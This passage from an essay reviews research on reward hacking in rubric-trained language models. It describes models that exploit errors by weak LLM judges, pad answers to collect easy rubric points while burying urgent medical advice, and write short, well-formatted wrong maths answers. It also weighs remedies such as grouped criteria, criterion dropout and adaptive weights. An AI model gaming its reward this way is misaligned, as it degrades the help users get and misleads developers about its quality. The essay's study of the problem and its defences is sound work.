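| Recommends fluids | 2 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends an unnecessary test | −2 | No | No |
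| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Answer A earns 4 points for the emergency advice and 2 for avoiding the test, out of a possible 10. Answer B earns 2 for each of three items, so both score 6, although most parents would need A more. B may also be easier for a model to learn, since it requires no judgement about when a fever is dangerous.

### Errors by the judge

A reward can rise even when the answers don't improve, either because the judge gives credit for criteria the answers don't meet or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed an experiment to separate these causes.

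Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used the cheap GPT-4o mini as its judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in the scores had to come from the judges.

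GPT-4o mini, also one of the Flourishing AI Benchmark's judges, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both fields. Although GPT-4o mini was right about four times in five, the model being trained gradually learned to exploit its mistakes.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, so most of the apparent new gains were false by the end. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the trained model exploited GPT-4o mini in the same way.

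Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required claim, or was on roughly the right topic. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. A second judge with the same weaknesses would therefore catch fewer errors than one might expect from a separate opinion.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence on medical questions outside the training set. The researchers trained the newer Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge and checked it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score from Claude peaked at 31 percent after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72 percent. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't make one score fall while the other rises. Claude also cost about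 twenty times as much to use, which explains why developers train with weaker judges.

### Gaps in the rubric

Accurate judging didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the original medical model with the one trained under the better judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

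After training, the model's answers scored about 1.1 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. Training with the more accurate judge reduced the loss of overall quality in medicine from 2.3 points to just under 1.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90 percent of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9 percent went to checking facts or penalizing unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or waste the reader's time. Their evidence for this explanation is correlational, because they did not train another model on a rubric with more penalties.

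Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar trade-off inside the rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B on general conversations and sorted the criteria into five dimensions: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. Within that dimension, scores for conciseness fell steadily because the model had learned to meet other criteria by adding redundant material.

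The rubric already had an indicator for conciseness, but it carried too little weight to offset the points a longer answer could gain elsewhere.

### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers on two measures. *Coverage*, the kind of score that training tries to raise, used detailed criteria specific to each conversation. *Appropriateness* used separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

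Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text.

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about a point, so deleting the key advice had no clear effect. The model does best by collecting the easiest points, like the invented clinic's manager who spent every spare hour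 on forms.

To test other explanations, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed one part of the training at a time. They also tried a new version of the rubric, called ProRubric, which groups the criteria and rewrites each group:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
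| Added up, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Added up, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric: groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The lower limit made answers 42 percent shorter but hardly improved them, so length alone wasn't the cause. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is strong evidence that adding up separate criteria caused some of the harm. This result doesn't refute Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because most of the loss remained however the researchers combined the criteria.

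The effect of adding up criteria also varied by subject. In a comparison of four fields, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Accurate measures and a misleading total

The total can mislead even when every component is measured accurately. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, with a reward that gave equal weight to a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Software could check all three against fixed rules, so the model had no lenient judge to exploit.

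Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 26 to 9 percent. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three points. As correct answers became rarer, training had fewer of them to reinforce.

After training, the model took three sets of competition and school mathematics problems. These are its average results, along with those of a model trained with adaptive weights, which changed as training went on:

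| Model | Correct | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The model with fixed weights had the best composite score of the three, although it was the worst at mathematics. Doubling the weight on correct answers relative to each of the other two weights raised its accuracy only to 45.9 percent, still below the untrained model's.

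With a different training algorithm, equal weights avoided the collapse and left accuracy at 54.3 percent, close to where it started. Another model, which began with 8.5 percent of answers correct, improved to 15.9 percent under the same equal weights. The risk of collapse depends on the model's initial ability and the training algorithm, as well as on the formula.

### Remedies and their limits

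Combining several judges is one of the older remedies for gaming. Before rubrics became common, developers often trained a reward model, which gives each answer a single overall score. Thomas Coste and colleagues studied groups of reward models, called ensembles, in a 2023 paper that Yuan and colleagues cite. In another study released later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it, according to the summary in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. One would expect this result if the models shared some of their errors.

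ProRubric divides a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a model meets a group's three criteria 90, 90 and 20 percent of the time, independently. It meets all three, and so earns the group's points, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 16.2 percent of the time. Raising the weakest rate to 30 percent increases this by 8.1 percentage points, while raising one of the others to 100 percent increases it by only 1.8. Scoring the criteria separately with equal weights would reward both improvements equally. Like a geometric mean, grouping them rewards progress on the weakest criterion most.

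The groups are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one by passing another. Models trained with ProRubric wrote about 9,800 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. They still scored 17 points lower than the untrained model on appropriateness.

Putting all the criteria into a single group would close that loophole, but about two thirds of the time it gave all the answers to a question the same reward, so the training had no better answer to reinforce. Similarly, a school far below a pass mark gets no credit for improving unless it reaches the mark. Giving partial credit within groups worked about as well as requiring a full pass.

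One overall judgement of the whole rubric also did about as well as ProRubric in medicine, but this leaves the judge to make unstated trade-offs between criteria.

Xia and colleagues compare answers to the same question within each dimension, put the differences on a common scale and give every dimension equal weight, so a dimension with twenty criteria no longer counts for more than one with two. In the last third of training, this raised the average score from 67.4 to 72.5 on a conversation test and from 40.7 to 49.7 on graduate-level science questions. The gain was only about two points in medicine, where the original rubrics were already more balanced.

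Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weighting gives more weight to measures that are low, unstable or no longer improving. It kept the mathematics model from learning to give neat but wrong answers, and it resembles the frequent revisions of the objective that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. Both methods can rebalance only what the reward already contains, and Yuan and colleagues warn that theirs does not check whether the measures are valid.

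Xia and colleagues also tried to fill gaps in the rubric with a reward model trained on people's general preferences. They used only the part of its score that the rubric's dimensions couldn't predict, to avoid rewarding the same quality twice. This can reward a quality the rubric leaves out without anyone having to name it, but the rubric then no longer shows everything the model being trained is rewarded for.

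Rubric Dropout removes a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. With Qwen3-8B, removing half the criteria raised the outside judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine.

Removing half the criteria during training slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the ordinary model lost 21.5 points after its peak, and the model trained with half the criteria still lost 16.4. The latter's best score was only slightly higher than the ordinary model's. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the method brought no gain in medicine.

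This tests random scoring more directly than any of the government cases, but random scoring may work here for a different reason. In Ederer and colleagues' theory, a worker faces one random draw and spreads effort to avoid a bad result. A model in training faces hundreds of draws, which on average favour the same answers as the full rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that the randomness mainly disrupts learning from answers that do well because of a single criterion.

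Repeated criteria weaken the method because they are rarely all removed at once. If three criteria measure nearly the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for loopholes in a rubric before training begins. One AI agent writes a bad answer that earns full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the revised rubrics did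 best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

The same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the bad answers, judged their quality and repaired the rubric, so a flaw it couldn't detect would probably remain after every round.

A developer could also stop training before the answers get worse, if there were a way to tell when. Mahmoud and colleagues found a partial way that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the model learned what the rubric asked for. In the runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

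This partly answers El-Mhamdi and Hoang's objection that nobody can observe the true goal, so nobody can know when to stop. But the signal followed the panel's rubric score, so it can show that a model has stopped learning the rubric, not that the rubric is leading it in the wrong direction.

### How far the comparison with governments holds

Several problems from the government cases also appeared in the AI experiments. Conciseness suffered much as follow-up appointments did at the English eye department, though the conversation rubric did give conciseness some weight. Naming a medical item was an easy way to earn points, as the computer driving licence was for English schools. A model could make up for missing emergency advice with reminders to drink water, as a Soviet director could make up for lower productivity with more output.

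AI training is harder to protect from gaming partly because it involves many more attempts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each training run scored eight answers to each of 64 questions at each of 300 steps, or 153,600 answers in all. A head teacher gets one set of exam results a year. A trick that works on one question can also spread quickly to the rest. If many rubrics reward being "well-organized", a model that starts every answer with a neat bulleted list can earn that reward on all of those questions, whatever the list says.

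The scores also tend to come from one source. In China, stuffing cotton into an air monitor did not change the satellite readings, which came from separate instruments. In rubric training, however, a single model usually grades every criterion, often in one pass, so a misleading writing style can raise many scores together. Judge models in the Flourishing AI Benchmark play different experts, such as a financial professional for finances, but a new role doesn't give a model new information or remove its blind spots. If the errors on the seven dimensions had a correlation of 0.8, averaging seven equally reliable scores would reduce the typical error by only about 9 percent.

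AI developers have an easier task in other ways. They can train the same model on the same questions several times and change only how the reward is calculated. This isolates the effect of the scoring, which the English government couldn't do as cleanly because it introduced new exams when it removed the computer driving licence from its tables. Developers can also save the model at every stage and go back to an earlier version if the answers get worse, whereas the farms in Riazan couldn't bring back the herds they had slaughtered.

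Outside checks are easier too, because developers can keep every answer and give it to a judge that played no part in training, whereas an auditor can't go back and time an ambulance that arrived last year. But a developer who tries fifty versions of a model and releases the one with the best outside score is training on that score, if only weakly.

Fresh judges can also disagree. In the science runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1 percent of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90 percent. Neither had seen a rubric. A third model could break the tie, but experts would have to check the answers to find out which judge was right. The reference panels in the other studies also consisted of AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that theirs agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but they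 don't rule out errors the panel shared with the judges it was checking.

All of these experiments graded AI answers rather than their effects on people's lives. In medicine, an AI model applied the doctors' criteria, and no patient acted on the advice. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether the advice their benchmark scores helps people flourish would require following them for a long time. They also tested only single replies, although someone who asks a chatbot about the meaning of life is likely to have a long conversation. England's waiting-time figures, despite their faults, referred to waits that patients had experienced, whereas a flourishing score of 72 doesn't indicate whether anyone who took the model's advice became healthier, less lonely or better able to pay the rent.
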